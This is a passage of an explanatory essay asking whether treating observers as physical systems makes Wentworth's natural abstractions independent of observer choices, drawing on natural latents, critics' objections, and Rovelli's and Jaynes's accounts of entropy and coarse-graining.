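# Does treating observers as physical systems show that natural abstractions do not depend on observer choices?

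## What is a natural abstraction, and where could an observer's choices be hidden in it?

A natural abstraction is a short summary of a complicated system that many different minds would arrive at on their own, because of how the world is. Temperature is the usual example. The air in a room consists of an enormous number of molecules, but one number for how hot it is is enough for people and thermostats, and probably for alien engineers too. The idea is related to an old philosophical dispute over natural kinds, the categories that supposedly follow real divisions in nature rather than human convention. Its current form comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want of them. His interest is partly practical, because if machines and people divide up the world in the same way, people can hope to find their own concepts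 inside a machine.

Critics object that the mathematics behind natural abstractions contains choices that the observer makes. Some defenders reply that observers are physical systems too, and that physics determines those choices. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the choices are, and a gas is the easiest example to see them in.

### A gas and its summaries

A liter of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A microstate is a complete description of that air, giving three position coordinates and three velocity components for every molecule, or about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. People instead record the air's pressure, volume and temperature, which in a dilute gas obey the ideal gas law PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant.

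Each value of the pressure covers a vast number of microstates. Coarse-graining means grouping microstates like this and treating all the members of a group as the same. The groups are called macrostates. Any rule for sorting microstates is a coarse-graining, however arbitrary, so pressure has no special status under this definition. One could instead sort by whether molecule number 17 is in the left half of the bottle, or by whether the number of molecules in the left half is odd.

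What favors pressure is prediction. Suppose that someone has data Y and wants to know about X. A function f(Y) is a summary statistic for X (statisticians say "sufficient statistic") when

P(X | Y) = P(X | f(Y)).

Someone who keeps only f(Y) then predicts X as well as someone who keeps all of Y. For example, Y could be the current state of the gas and X its state an hour from now. Exact knowledge of Y would determine X through the laws of motion, but even the smallest error in Y grows with every collision until the prediction is worthless, except for quantities that collisions cannot change. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) uses the example of balls that bounce around a box without losing energy. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay constant, while chaos wipes out all other information about the initial state. So anyone with slightly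 imperfect data can predict the gas's later state as well from a few numbers as from 10²³.

However, the formula includes a query, X, which is whatever the observer is trying to predict or control. A summary statistic is always a summary for some query.

### The hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes from the gas to most physical systems. He divides it into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" from the system has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems will learn to use roughly the same summaries. He treats the first two as empirical matters and hopes for theorems about convergence.

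His examples go beyond gases. A gear contains a huge number of vibrating atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. A resistor affects the rest of its circuit through V = IR, not through the shape of its wire. The speed of a sled on a hill could in principle depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter can reproduce it by controlling about a dozen of them.

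Wentworth argues, in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that different minds should converge on these summaries because they contain information that matters to many things in many places, which any particular agent is likely to need, whatever its goals. He also gave an argument from language in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. But there are so many ways of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that a learner who worked by elimination would need, by his rough estimate, two to the power of a million labeled samples. He concludes that the baby must start with a short list of candidate concepts.

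That is a strong argument that human beings share a short list, but a weaker one about minds in general, because the baby and the parent holding the apple have the same kind of eyes, live at the same scale and want many of the same things.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

The phrase "information relevant far away" needs a precise definition, and Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell now use the natural latent. A latent variable is a quantity that a model posits to explain the data, as the bias of a die explains its rolls. When a system is divided into parts X₁, …, Xₙ, a latent Λ is natural over those parts if it meets two conditions.

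The first is mediation:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

The parts are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for all the dependence between them. Once you know Λ, observing one part doesn't help you predict the others.

The other is redundancy. In the general form of Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Natural Latents: The Math*, it amounts to

P(Λ | X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(Λ | X₋ᵢ) for every i,

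where X₋ᵢ stands for all the parts except the i-th. An observer can ignore any one part and still know as much about Λ as before. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a stricter version, H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i. H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty in bits, so here each part by itself is enough to work out Λ. Real systems meet either version only approximately, and the 2025 paper allows for this by replacing the zero with a small error ε.

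Take two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in either chunk gives the temperature, which is redundancy. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk reveal next to nothing about the motions in the other, which is mediation. So temperature is a natural latent over the two chunks. (If the pressure can vary as well, the latent is the pair of them.)

A natural latent has to meet both conditions because each rules out candidates that the other allows. A full record of every molecule between the two chunks would satisfy mediation, but it contains far too much information to reconstruct from one chunk, so it fails redundancy. The single bit "is it hotter than 50 °C?" satisfies redundancy but contains too little information to mediate, since even among gases above 50 °C, measuring one chunk at 61 °C still tells us that the other is at 61 °C. Temperature lies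 between these two, and *Natural Latents: The Math* proves that the same ordering holds in general. Any latent that mediates between the parts contains at least the information in the natural latent. The 2025 paper uses this fact to prove its theorem about translating one agent's latents into another's. Any latent that can be recovered from each part contains at most the information in the natural latent. Two natural latents over the same parts must therefore carry the same information, up to the approximation error.

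This is a real uniqueness result, and it holds *over the same parts*.

### The list of variables

Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that their two agents can agree on some way to divide what they observe into the variables X₁, …, Xₙ. In a 2023 review of Wentworth's research program, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that every definition he had offered depended on a prior division into variables, and that quite ordinary changes of variable can alter what is redundant.

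Suppose two particles on a line are always both near +1 or both near −1. Observing either particle reveals which side the pair is on. But a physicist can equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the separation between the particles. In that description, only the center of mass reveals the side. Both descriptions are complete, and physicists routinely use both.

Three bits make the same point without any geometry. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be copies of one fair coin flip, so that X₁ = X₂ = X₃. Now relabel:

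- Y₁ = X₁
- Y₂ = X₁ XOR X₂
- Y₃ = X₁ XOR X₃

XOR gives 0 when two bits agree and 1 when they differ. The copies always agree, so Y₂ and Y₃ are always 0.

| Coin | X₁, X₂, X₃ | Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tails | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Over the Xs, the coin is a natural latent. The coin determines every copy, so mediation holds, and every copy reveals the coin, so redundancy holds even in the strict version. Over the Ys, mediation still holds but redundancy fails. Y₂ and Y₃ are always 0, so without Y₁ the chance of heads stays at one half. The coin is therefore not a natural latent over the Ys. Because the three Ys are independent of each other, the only natural latent over them is a constant, which carries no information.

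The relabeling doesn't change the coin. It is reversible (X₂ = Y₁ XOR Y₂, and X₃ = Y₁ XOR Y₃), and each row of the table contains exactly one bit of information. The reverse relabeling turns one coin and two constant registers into three registers that each carry the coin's result.

An observer who made one direct reading and two comparisons would have the Ys as raw data. Y₂ indicates whether the first two records differ, and many instruments measure differences. A voltmeter measures the difference in potential between two points, and a pan balance compares two weights. The example proves that some relabelings matter, but not that all relabelings are equally natural.

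Wentworth replied to the three critics on this point that the "local/causal structure of our universe" gives a strongly preferred way of dividing it up, and he expects that to be enough for abstractions to converge. He argued that variables mixing the states of five distant patches of spacetime make no sense as a starting point, and that an agent's senses would not normally deliver those states already mixed. An observer can still choose how to describe each patch internally, but he argued that this choice makes no difference to the abstraction. The coin example supports this last claim. If the three records are in three separate rooms, swapping 0 and 1 in the second room preserves the redundancy, because that room still reveals the coin. Destroying the redundancy requires mixing the contents of different rooms, as Y₂ does.

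The critics remained skeptical of the distinction between local and scrambled variables. The center of mass of a large body mixes the positions of all its particles, yet it is about as legitimate as a physical variable can be. A series of small local mixings on overlapping neighborhoods also adds up to a mixing of many variables, so the distinction is less sharp than it looks.

Locality also leaves the size of the patches open, and that size can determine whether a variable counts as a natural latent. Suppose a die of unknown bias is rolled a thousand times. A single roll cannot reveal the bias, but a batch of five hundred can give a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell recommend batches of this kind because they give much better error bounds. Under their strict redundancy condition, the bias is an approximate natural latent over two batches of five hundred, but not over a thousand separate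 rolls. Wentworth writes in his slides for a Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". The existence of such chunks is a substantial fact about the world, but critics can still ask who chooses them.

### How far is "far away"?

Wentworth's formal work from that period defines distance by nested Markov blankets rather than physical length. A Markov blanket is a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside has to pass. As he explained on AXRP, he models the world as a causal graph and surrounds a system with these blankets. The information relevant far away is whatever survives passing through many of them. The blankets can be growing spheres in spacetime, but he added that other surfaces would work, and that they need not be surfaces at all.

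The host, Daniel Filan, asked about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rate of everyone inside. If we draw the blankets outward along the first beam, the abstraction of the house is a television episode, whereas along the second it is the heart rate. Wentworth agreed that different directions can give different abstractions. He also described newer versions of the theory that don't use blankets. In these, the episode is an abstraction localized to the cone of air that carries it, much as a gear's speed is localized to the gear. That seems a reasonable fix, because both signals now count and nobody has to choose a direction.

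Defining a natural abstraction as the information that stays relevant far away leaves open how far away to look. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in the noise for anyone in another galaxy, whereas the theorems they reviewed described the limit of infinite distance. Wentworth conceded the point, and later said that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. The same choice arises with time. The current temperature of a mug of coffee helps predict its state a minute from now, but not tomorrow, when it will have cooled to room temperature.

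Natural latents handle finite systems better, but an observer still has to choose a distance when choosing the parts. Molecules that have just collided have correlated motions that the temperature does not account for, so mediation holds only if the chunks of gas are some distance apart. The person who picks the chunks decides how far apart they are.

This is probably the least damaging of the hidden choices. A defender can treat distance as a scale, like a microscope's magnification, and claim only that all observers working at a given scale will find the same abstractions.

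### Relevant to what?

The query is harder to dismiss. Martín Soto, another researcher interested in the foundations of agency, suggested to Wentworth that pressure is a useful abstraction because people are large-scale patterns themselves and so care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure.

Wentworth disagreed, saying that pressure, volume and temperature remain summary statistics even for that query, because chaos prevents anyone with realistic data from predicting the particle better than those three numbers allow. He granted an exception for a query like the tenth most significant bit of the particle's position, where nothing helps and the best summary is therefore no summary. Soto replied that knowing which group a microstate belongs to when grouped by pressure gives no information about its group when grouped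 by the particle's position, and vice versa.

They are both right, because a summary can be sufficient but useless. For example, an observer might ask whether particle 17 in a sealed bottle of known volume will be in the left half an hour from now. The answer is fifty-fifty whether the observer knows the pressure or knows nothing. Pressure therefore satisfies P(X | Y) = P(X | f(Y)) for this query, but so does a summary that contains no information, and an observer with no other interests would have no reason to form the concept of pressure.

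Soto's general objection is that this makes the definition circular. To call a partition of microstates natural because it helps to predict or control other partitions, one must already care about those others. Soto thinks we can't avoid the circularity by saying that pressure is useful for many queries, whichever ones an observer has, because for any other partition, one can always construct as many partitions that depend on it as depend on pressure.

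We can check this in a world with four equally likely microstates, a, b, c and d, that moves one step each day, from a to b to c to d and back to a. There are three ways to split the four into equal halves: ab|cd, ac|bd and ad|bc. Someone who knows which half of ab|cd the world is in today can predict with certainty which half of ad|bc it will be in tomorrow, but has only even odds of guessing the right half of either other split. Knowing the world's half in any other split also gives one certain prediction and two with even odds, so no split is more useful than another.

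Adding more microstates does not help. If the microstates are equally likely, the dynamics is reversible, and the splits are equal in size, then permuting the microstates can turn any split into any other without changing the full set of possible queries. So if every query counts equally, "is the pressure above its median?" is no better than a query that divides the microstates into two random halves.

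So "many queries" has to mean many queries of some favored kind. Wentworth's phrase about many things in many *places* suggests questions about what is happening in particular regions of space. That restriction is sensible, but it assumes that the world is already divided into local parts, so the answer about queries depends on the answer about variables.

Several people raised a related worry in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island, sometimes a fictitious one, and following its position against the stars. They found Western maps very hard to interpret, and Western anthropologists were just as baffled by the third island. Another commenter compared abstraction to data compression, where the best lossy compression of a file depends on what the user cares about, although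 the best lossless compression does not. If a natural summary is too big for a mind to hold, what the mind leaves out may depend on its values.

Wentworth answered that minds can differ in which natural abstractions they use without differing over what the natural abstractions are. For example, a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow. But he denies that two people could have concepts of snow that are arbitrarily close yet different. He thinks natural abstractions are roughly discrete, and that an agent's goals affect only which ones it uses. This accounts for the snow example, and perhaps the navigators, but it doesn't answer Soto's question about what determines the set of natural abstractions in the first place.

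### A circular definition or a free parameter?

A definition is circular when it relies on the thing it defines. "A dog is an animal with the features that all dogs share" is circular because finding the shared features requires already knowing which animals are dogs.

Even a circular definition can have a definite solution. Wentworth has compared such definitions to pairs of equations. The pair x = 2y and y = x/2 is one equation written twice, so it doesn't determine either unknown. The pair x = 2y and y = x − 3 looks just as circular, since each equation defines one unknown in terms of the other, but it has the single solution x = 6, y = 3. Clustering algorithms work this way. A cluster's center depends on its members, which in turn depend on the center, so the algorithm updates them alternately until neither changes.

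The conditions for a natural latent are not circular, since neither mentions coins or temperatures, so they do not need the cure. Given a probability distribution and a list of parts, either some latent satisfies the conditions or none does. Replacing the Xs with the Ys changed the input, and the output changed as a result. The choice of parts is therefore a free parameter, like the choice of reference frame for velocity. A passenger on a train moves at 0 km/h relative to the seat and 100 km/h relative to the track, and this does not make velocity circular. The free parameter is a problem for natural abstractions because calling them "natural" implies that the world determines which ones are correct, and nobody claims that about the passenger's two speeds.

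Real circularity returns when someone uses the answer to set the parameter. If a theorist chooses the Xs over the Ys because the coin shows up in the Xs, then finding the coin is a result of that choice. Likewise, if pressure is natural because it predicts macroscopic quantities, and quantities count as macroscopic because they resemble pressure, then Soto's charge is correct.

A defender could answer this objection by showing that every setting of the parameter gives the same abstractions. The coin example rules that out for arbitrary relabelings, and the four-microstate example rules it out for equally weighted queries. The defender could instead find something other than the describer that sets the parameter, and specify it without mentioning the abstractions it will produce. One candidate is the locality of physical law. Another is the observer's own body. A commenter under *Natural Latents: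 The Math* remarked that an agent's sensors and actuators sit at particular places in spacetime, so the world forces some division into parts on any agent that lives in it.

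## How does the embedded-observer reply go?

The reply begins with the observer's body. A gas can affect a person's skin, eardrums, or perhaps a gauge only in certain ways, so someone who describes the gas by its pressure did not choose that description from all possible groupings of microstates. If physics determines how the gas can affect the observer, the argument goes, then physics also determines the grouping that critics said the observer chose.

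### The argument written out

Defenders have mostly made this argument in passing, in comments and conversations. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An observer is a physical subsystem of the world it observes.
2. The rest of the world affects the observer only through local interactions, and these have limited precision.
3. The observer can use only those distinctions between states of the world that reach it through these interactions.
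4. The dynamics, meaning the laws of motion together with the observer's physical construction, fixes which distinctions those are.
5. So the observer does not freely choose the variables in which it describes the world, or the queries it can pursue.

The distinctions in premise 3 are the observer's accessible distinctions, S. A thermometer shows where they come from. Air molecules strike each square centimeter of its bulb about 3 × 10²³ times a second, and the liquid takes several seconds to respond, so the reading reflects the average effect of roughly 10²⁴ impacts. If two molecules on the far side of the room swapped velocities, the reading would stay the same. If the average energy of all the molecules rose by one percent, the reading would rise by about 3 °C. So whatever the person reading it chooses, the thermometer's S includes the difference between 20 °C and 23 °C but not the difference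 between molecule 17 being on the left and being on the right.

But somebody built the thermometer to respond to temperature, so a critic could say the builder made the choice instead. Skin is a better example for the defender because nobody designed it, although one can then ask why evolution produced skin that feels heat.

We can also write S as a rule for sorting microstates. Let R be the record that the interaction leaves in the observer. Two microstates x and x′ belong to the same class when

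P(R | x) = P(R | x′),

so that no record the observer might end up with favors one over the other. This is a coarse-graining, and the observer's wishes don't appear in it. With real instruments the two sides are only ever roughly equal, and then the classes have no sharp edges. A thermometer that can't separate 20.0 °C from 20.1 °C, or 20.1 °C from 20.2 °C, may still separate 20.0 °C from 20.5 °C.

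Most of the weight rests on premise 4, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli has defended in a version of his own.

The critics found hidden choices of variables, distance and query. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to settle the choice of variables. In the example where three rooms each hold a copy of one coin flip, an observer with a sensor in every room receives the three records separately. Its raw data are the Xs, and it never had to choose them over the Ys.

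Premise 2 is meant to settle which variables count as "nearby". Wentworth left this open in his 2020 essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, writing that the choice "may vary by application". An embedded observer has a location, a size and a level of noise in its senses, and these would determine the choice.

Premise 3 also limits the queries, since an observer could never check its answer to a question about a difference outside S. But which of the remaining queries an observer will care about still depends on its goals.

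### Wentworth's answer to Soto

The clearest statement of the reply in the debate on natural abstractions comes from Wentworth's conversation with Martín Soto, which Soto published in 2024. When Soto pressed him on the observer who cares only about one particle's position, Wentworth answered that "you don't get to pick which macrostates to track", because what observers can observe determines what they can distinguish.

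He granted that an observer can still discard part of what it observes. In a gas, chaos leaves only pressure, volume and temperature worth keeping, so an observer that did this would keep even less than those three.

Soto then restated the position in his own terms. His sensory receptors give him a limited set of partitions, S, that he can track. He can't process all of that information, so his only choice is which of it to discard. Pressure, volume and temperature are a natural abstraction in this situation because they hold nearly all the information in S, or nearly all of it that bears on something he cares about. He concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because an observer with different receptors would have a different S and might have different summary statistics too.

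Wentworth replied, "Yup, that all sounds right."

Soto's restatement makes a real change to the definition of a summary statistic. That definition has two blanks, the data Y and the query X. If we want a summary for the whole of S, we can fill in both blanks from S:

P(s₂ | s₁) = P(s₂ | f(s₁)),

where s₁ is everything the observer registers now and s₂ is everything it will register later. The separate query has disappeared, and nobody has to say what counts as relevant. This is a genuine gain for the defender. The price is that both s₁ and s₂ depend on the observer's body, so a different body gives a different equation.

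One line of a chat is limited evidence. Soto said only that the summaries *might* differ, and Wentworth had just given a reason to think that for a gas they would not. The two later agreed that capable observers extend their senses with instruments, which could make their abstractions converge again. Still, Wentworth accepted an account on which an abstraction is natural relative to an S, and that sounds quite different from something he had said earlier.

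### Independent of any observer?

In a 2019 discussion of whether there is a fact of the matter about what a bacterium wants, Wentworth wrote that there are clearly "natural" abstractions "independent of any observer". His example was the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a flowing fluid by the average density and momentum in each small cell of space. To predict these quantities in one cell, you need only the same quantities in the neighboring cells and some general properties of the fluid. If you also track how lopsided the distribution of molecular speeds is in each cell, you may need further statistics to predict that, and then more statistics to predict those. If you instead stop tracking density in some cells, your predictions for the cells around them go wrong. Density and momentum therefore form a self-contained set, and one can argue this without referring to anyone's senses.

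Wentworth took the same position in 2021, in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*. A commenter worried that he would build both the simulated world and the "perceiver" that looked for abstractions in it, so his results might reflect his own assumptions. Wentworth answered that information at a distance is "more a property of the universe than of the observer", like the conservation of energy. He accepted that there is an implicit observer, since somebody has to write the equations down, but he thought this had little practical importance. He argued that aliens with a radically different physics would still need energy conservation somewhere in their predictions, and that energy is conserved in places no human will ever see. By 2025 he was calling his approach "territory-first".

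Wentworth could hold both views if the universe fixes the list of natural abstractions and an observer's senses, like its goals, affect only which items on the list it uses. He says roughly this in a comment on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 critique of his hypothesis. But on Soto's definition, there is no list until somebody supplies an S.

There are two replies to the critics. The first is that the world determines the abstractions by itself, as with the fluid. If that works, it makes no difference whether observers are embedded. The second relies on the observer's body and senses, which vary from one observer to the next. They matter only if the world leaves more than one candidate abstraction, and in that case different bodies might select different ones.

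Wentworth's 2019 essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* argues that an embedded observer has to abstract because its map of the world is smaller than the world that contains it. A sheet of paper has no room for the position of every atom in the streets of New York, so a street map has to leave things out, and so does a brain. (He allows an exception for a world so symmetrical that a short description captures all of it.) This is a good argument that every embedded observer must abstract somehow, but it doesn't establish how.

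The essay lists that as work still to be done. One problem on the list is to construct the smallest map that answers a given class of queries about a given territory, but somebody still has to supply the queries. Another is to work out, from the territory alone, which classes of queries a small map could answer. For example, our world contains many things with bark and branches, and these nearly always have leaves too, so a compact concept of "tree" answers many questions about particular trees. Solving this second problem would help the defender far more, because the queries would then come from the territory.

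### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who find the embedded-observer reply convincing may have any of three conclusions in mind:

- The choice of abstractions is not arbitrary.
- The choice is not the observer's to make.
- The result is the same for all observers.

Children don't choose their first language, and there is a complete explanation of why each child speaks the one she does, but it still depends on where she grows up. A girl who grows up in Helsinki speaks Finnish, while a girl who grows up in Beijing speaks Mandarin.

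The premises show that the choice is not arbitrary, because premise 4 gives a physical reason for it. They also show that the choice is not up to the observer, at least in the sense that no observer can decide to work with distinctions that never reach it, though some freedom may remain inside S. But they do not show that the result is the same for every observer, which the convergence part of Wentworth's hypothesis requires.

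The world of four microstates, which steps each day from a to b to c to d and back to a, is enough to prove it. Suppose one observer has a light that is on in a and b, and another has one that is on in a and c.

| Microstate | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer's light | on | on | off | off |
| Second observer's light | on | off | on | off |

If the first observer remembers yesterday's reading, it can work out today's exact microstate. For example, two "on" days in a row mean that the world is now in b. Its best model of the world is a cycle of four states. The second observer sees its light alternate forever, so it can never tell a from c, and its best model is a switch that flips once a day. Both observers can predict their own lights perfectly, but only the first can also predict the other's. Neither chose its wiring, and the dynamics fixes what each can register, yet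 they end up with different summaries.

A defender might object that this world has no space, so premise 2, which concerns local interactions, does not apply to it. The three-room example does have space. One observer could have a sensor in every room and receive X₁, X₂ and X₃. The other could have a sensor in room 1 and two devices on cables, one reporting only whether rooms 1 and 2 differ and the other only whether rooms 1 and 3 differ. It would receive Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. Every signal travels along a local path, and the two observers have the same S, since both can tell heads from tails and there is nothing else to distinguish. But the coin is a natural latent over the first observer's readings and not over the second's.

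So the reply works only if the coupling fixes both S and how the information in S is divided among separate channels. The second observer could calculate what is in room 2 from its own readings, because X₂ = Y₁ XOR Y₂. But an observer that is free to recombine its readings is choosing its variables again, which the reply was supposed to rule out.

Wentworth earlier answered this kind of example by saying that senses don't normally mix the states of places that are far apart before delivering them. That may well be true of most animals, but it is an extra premise, and there are mild exceptions for places that are close together. For example, many of the cells that carry signals from the human retina to the brain respond to the contrast between a small patch of the image and its surroundings. In the discussion under *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth calls the choice of axes "still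 a separate degree of freedom". He expects abstractions to be robust to it, which amounts to predicting that all reasonable choices will give the same answer.

### What would make the result the same for everyone?

The translation theorem of Wentworth and Lorell gives one sufficient condition for one agent's latent to be a function of another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that accounts for the dependence between the observables. If Alice's latent is natural over the pair, it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. No weaker condition guarantees this, because Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Anything Alice can be sure of finding in Bob's model must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

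Alice and Bob don't need to share all their observables, which helps the defender a good deal, because two observers with very different senses may still have some overlap. But the theorem takes the overlap as given, along with its division into X₁ and X₂. To get from the four premises to the same result for everyone, a defender has to add that any two observers share at least two observables, divide them the same way and agree on their statistics. The observers of the three rooms share only one reading, the record in room 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Even when observers share a pair, the only natural latent over it may be a constant.

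In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (2023), Wentworth tried to close part of the gap by looking at the observer's internal structure. Suppose a brain or a neural network starts out passing almost no information between its distant parts, and building each long internal channel takes a lot of selection. A channel between two points where the system touches the world will then form only if the world just outside one point carries information about the world just outside the other. When those places are far apart, the information they share is a natural abstraction by his definition. So the summaries that travel long distances inside the system should match summaries that travel long distances outside it. He notes that the reverse need not hold, since the environment may contain abstractions that never appear inside the system.

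A commenter objected to the starting point on the grounds that an untrained network whose layers are all the same width can preserve its entire input, although in a scrambled form. Wentworth agreed that this was probably right for neural networks on the simplest way of modeling them. The embedded-observer reply faces a further difficulty because the argument takes the points of contact between a system and the world as given. Two systems that touch the world in different places could each develop a perfect internal match to different abstractions.

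### A test for the reply

To remove the circularity, the reply must first define a class of observers without mentioning the abstractions in dispute. It must then work out from the dynamics what each observer in the class can register, and through which channels, and compare the summaries they end up with. If these are the same for every observer in the class, allowing for translation and small errors, the reply has removed the circularity. If they depend on which observer we pick, the reply has moved the circularity from the choice of variables to the choice of the observer's body.

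The verdict could differ from one abstraction to another. Temperature might pass for a very wide class of observers while the color blue fails.

It is easy to cheat at the first step. Similarly, in *Public Static* (2020), Wentworth described a street map as an abstraction that answers a class of queries, then defined that class as everything one can deduce from the map. He admitted that this seemed like "cheating", because by that standard anything is an abstraction of anything. He fixed it by specifying the queries independently, as questions about variables far away. The class of "observers that respond to macroscopic quantities" has the same defect. "Systems made of many atoms that form records through local interactions" looks like a fairer class, since its definition doesn't refer to pressure or anything defined by its resemblance to pressure.

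One can also cheat by making the class of observers too narrow. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when observers converge, it is almost entirely because they resemble each other. If the hypothesis covers only observers with similar senses, environments, physical constraints and goals, it comes close to what the paper calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, on which systems converge if they are exactly the same in every respect. A class of healthy human adults would pass the test for thousands of concepts, but this would tell us very little.

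Soto has suggested a softer standard, under which a property is natural if it is a good summary on average for most observers. He admits that the average would be hard to define. If every individual counted equally, for example, the average would mostly reflect insects, which far outnumber people.

Wentworth accepts that his hypothesis can be tested in roughly this way. In his comment on *Abstractions are not Natural*, he wrote that if observers in the same environment failed to converge because they had different constraints or goals, that would be a standard way to falsify it. He added that the observers must have developed fairly general-purpose capabilities, because full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. That is reasonable as a claim about the world, but it can't also define a capable observer. If it did, any observer that lacked the abstractions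 would not count as capable, and the hypothesis could not be falsified. The defender has to measure capability in some other way, perhaps by the range of tasks an observer can complete, and someone has to choose those tasks.

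## Do physical couplings fix the coarse-graining?

The physicist Carlo Rovelli reached something very close to premise 4 while thinking about the direction of time. Hot tea cools, and cold tea never warms itself by drawing heat from the room. All such cases fall under the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. But the laws that govern individual molecules work just as well backward as forward. If an insulated glass holds half-melted ice at noon, nearly all the microstates it could be in lead to more of the ice having melted by one o'clock. If we follow the same laws backward, nearly all those microstates also imply that more of the ice had melted at eleven, when in fact less had. Physicists usually explain this by supposing that the universe began in an extremely unusual microstate with very low entropy.

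In *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014), Rovelli suggested that the microstate was ordinary and that the way we interact with the universe is unusual. He calls the idea "speculative but intriguing" in *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021). To support it, he had to argue that nobody gets to choose the coarse-graining, and that argument matters to the debate on natural abstractions whether or not the idea is right.

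### Entropy depends on a list of variables

Take a microstate s and a list of macroscopic variables A₁, A₂ and so on. In *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015), Rovelli defines the entropy of s relative to that list as

S = log ∫_Γ ds′ ∏ₙ δ(Aₙ(s′) − Aₙ(s)).

Γ is the set of all microstates, and the δ factors keep only those microstates s′ that agree with s on every variable in the list. The formula therefore measures how many microstates someone who knows only those variables could not tell apart from the actual one, and takes the logarithm. Adding variables to the list generally leaves fewer such microstates, which lowers the entropy.

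If entropy depends on which macroscopic variables somebody picks, then the second law seems to depend on that choice too. Rovelli answers that nobody picks them. Tea cools regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules. On his account, a system's macroscopic variables are the ones through which it interacts with something else, and the corresponding entropy describes that interaction.

His example is a box of air. If the air can affect the outside world only by pushing on an ordinary piston, the relevant entropy is a function of the total volume V, because the piston responds to V. Now suppose two pistons replace it, one that lets oxygen through and confines only the nitrogen, and one that lets nitrogen through and confines only the oxygen. Each gas then has its own volume, and the outside world can change one without changing the other. This change in coupling makes the entropy a function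 of two volumes, even though the air is the same and nobody has learned anything new about it.

### Two kinds of argon

The physicist E. T. Jaynes had used almost the same apparatus in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992) to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. The paper starts from the old puzzle of why mixing equal amounts of two different gases raises entropy by nR ln 2, however alike the gases are, while mixing two samples of the same gas doesn't raise it at all.

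To explain this, Jaynes asks us to imagine two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 can dissolve in "whifnium", an undiscovered element. Chemists today would assign no entropy to the mixing of A1 with A2, and all their measurements would agree. Then someone discovers whifnium and makes a piston from it. A2 passes through the piston but A1 pushes against it, so A1 does work as it expands. A second piston, made of "whafnium", lets A1 through, and A2 does work by pushing against it.

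For half a mole of each kind at 300 K, the entropy of mixing is R ln 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin. Multiplying by the temperature gives about 1,700 joules of work, enough to lift a 10-kilogram weight about 17 meters. An onlooker who believed all argon was alike would think the second law had failed, because heat from the surroundings would have turned entirely into work while the argon ended up with the same temperature, pressure and energy as before.

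Jaynes concludes that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. He calls entropy "anthropomorphic" and says it represents human information. Rovelli says entropy depends on physical couplings rather than knowledge. In practice, their views are closer than this suggests.

A chemist today who learned about A1 and A2 but had no whifnium could not use the knowledge to extract work. The right pair of pistons would extract work even in an empty laboratory. Jaynes himself ties the new information to a new ability to control the gas. In *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, Robertson and Prunkl (2023) take a similar middle position, arguing that cases like these make thermodynamics relative to an agent's resources rather than centered on human beings.

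One of Jaynes's points, however, counts against the embedded-observer reply. He says that the experimenter is "at liberty to choose his macrovariables", and that even after the discovery of whifnium, people could leave the pistons unused and still apply the old thermodynamics correctly. A person still chooses which piston to install, even though physics determines which variables that piston responds to. There is also no final list of options, because A2 might turn out to be a mixture of two further kinds, which a third element could separate, and so on.

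### Twenty balls and a million couplings

Rovelli turns his account of macroscopic variables into a model of N large balls moving around a box. The box also contains 2ᴺ small balls of negligible mass, one for every subset of the large ones. Each small ball is attracted toward the average position of the large balls in its subset, and the other large balls do not affect it. Each small ball therefore interacts with many large ones, but only through a single number.

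Let N be 20, which gives 1,048,576 subsets. To keep the arithmetic simple, we record only which half of the box each large ball is in, so there are 2²⁰ microstates. Each small ball responds to how many members of its subset are in the right half.

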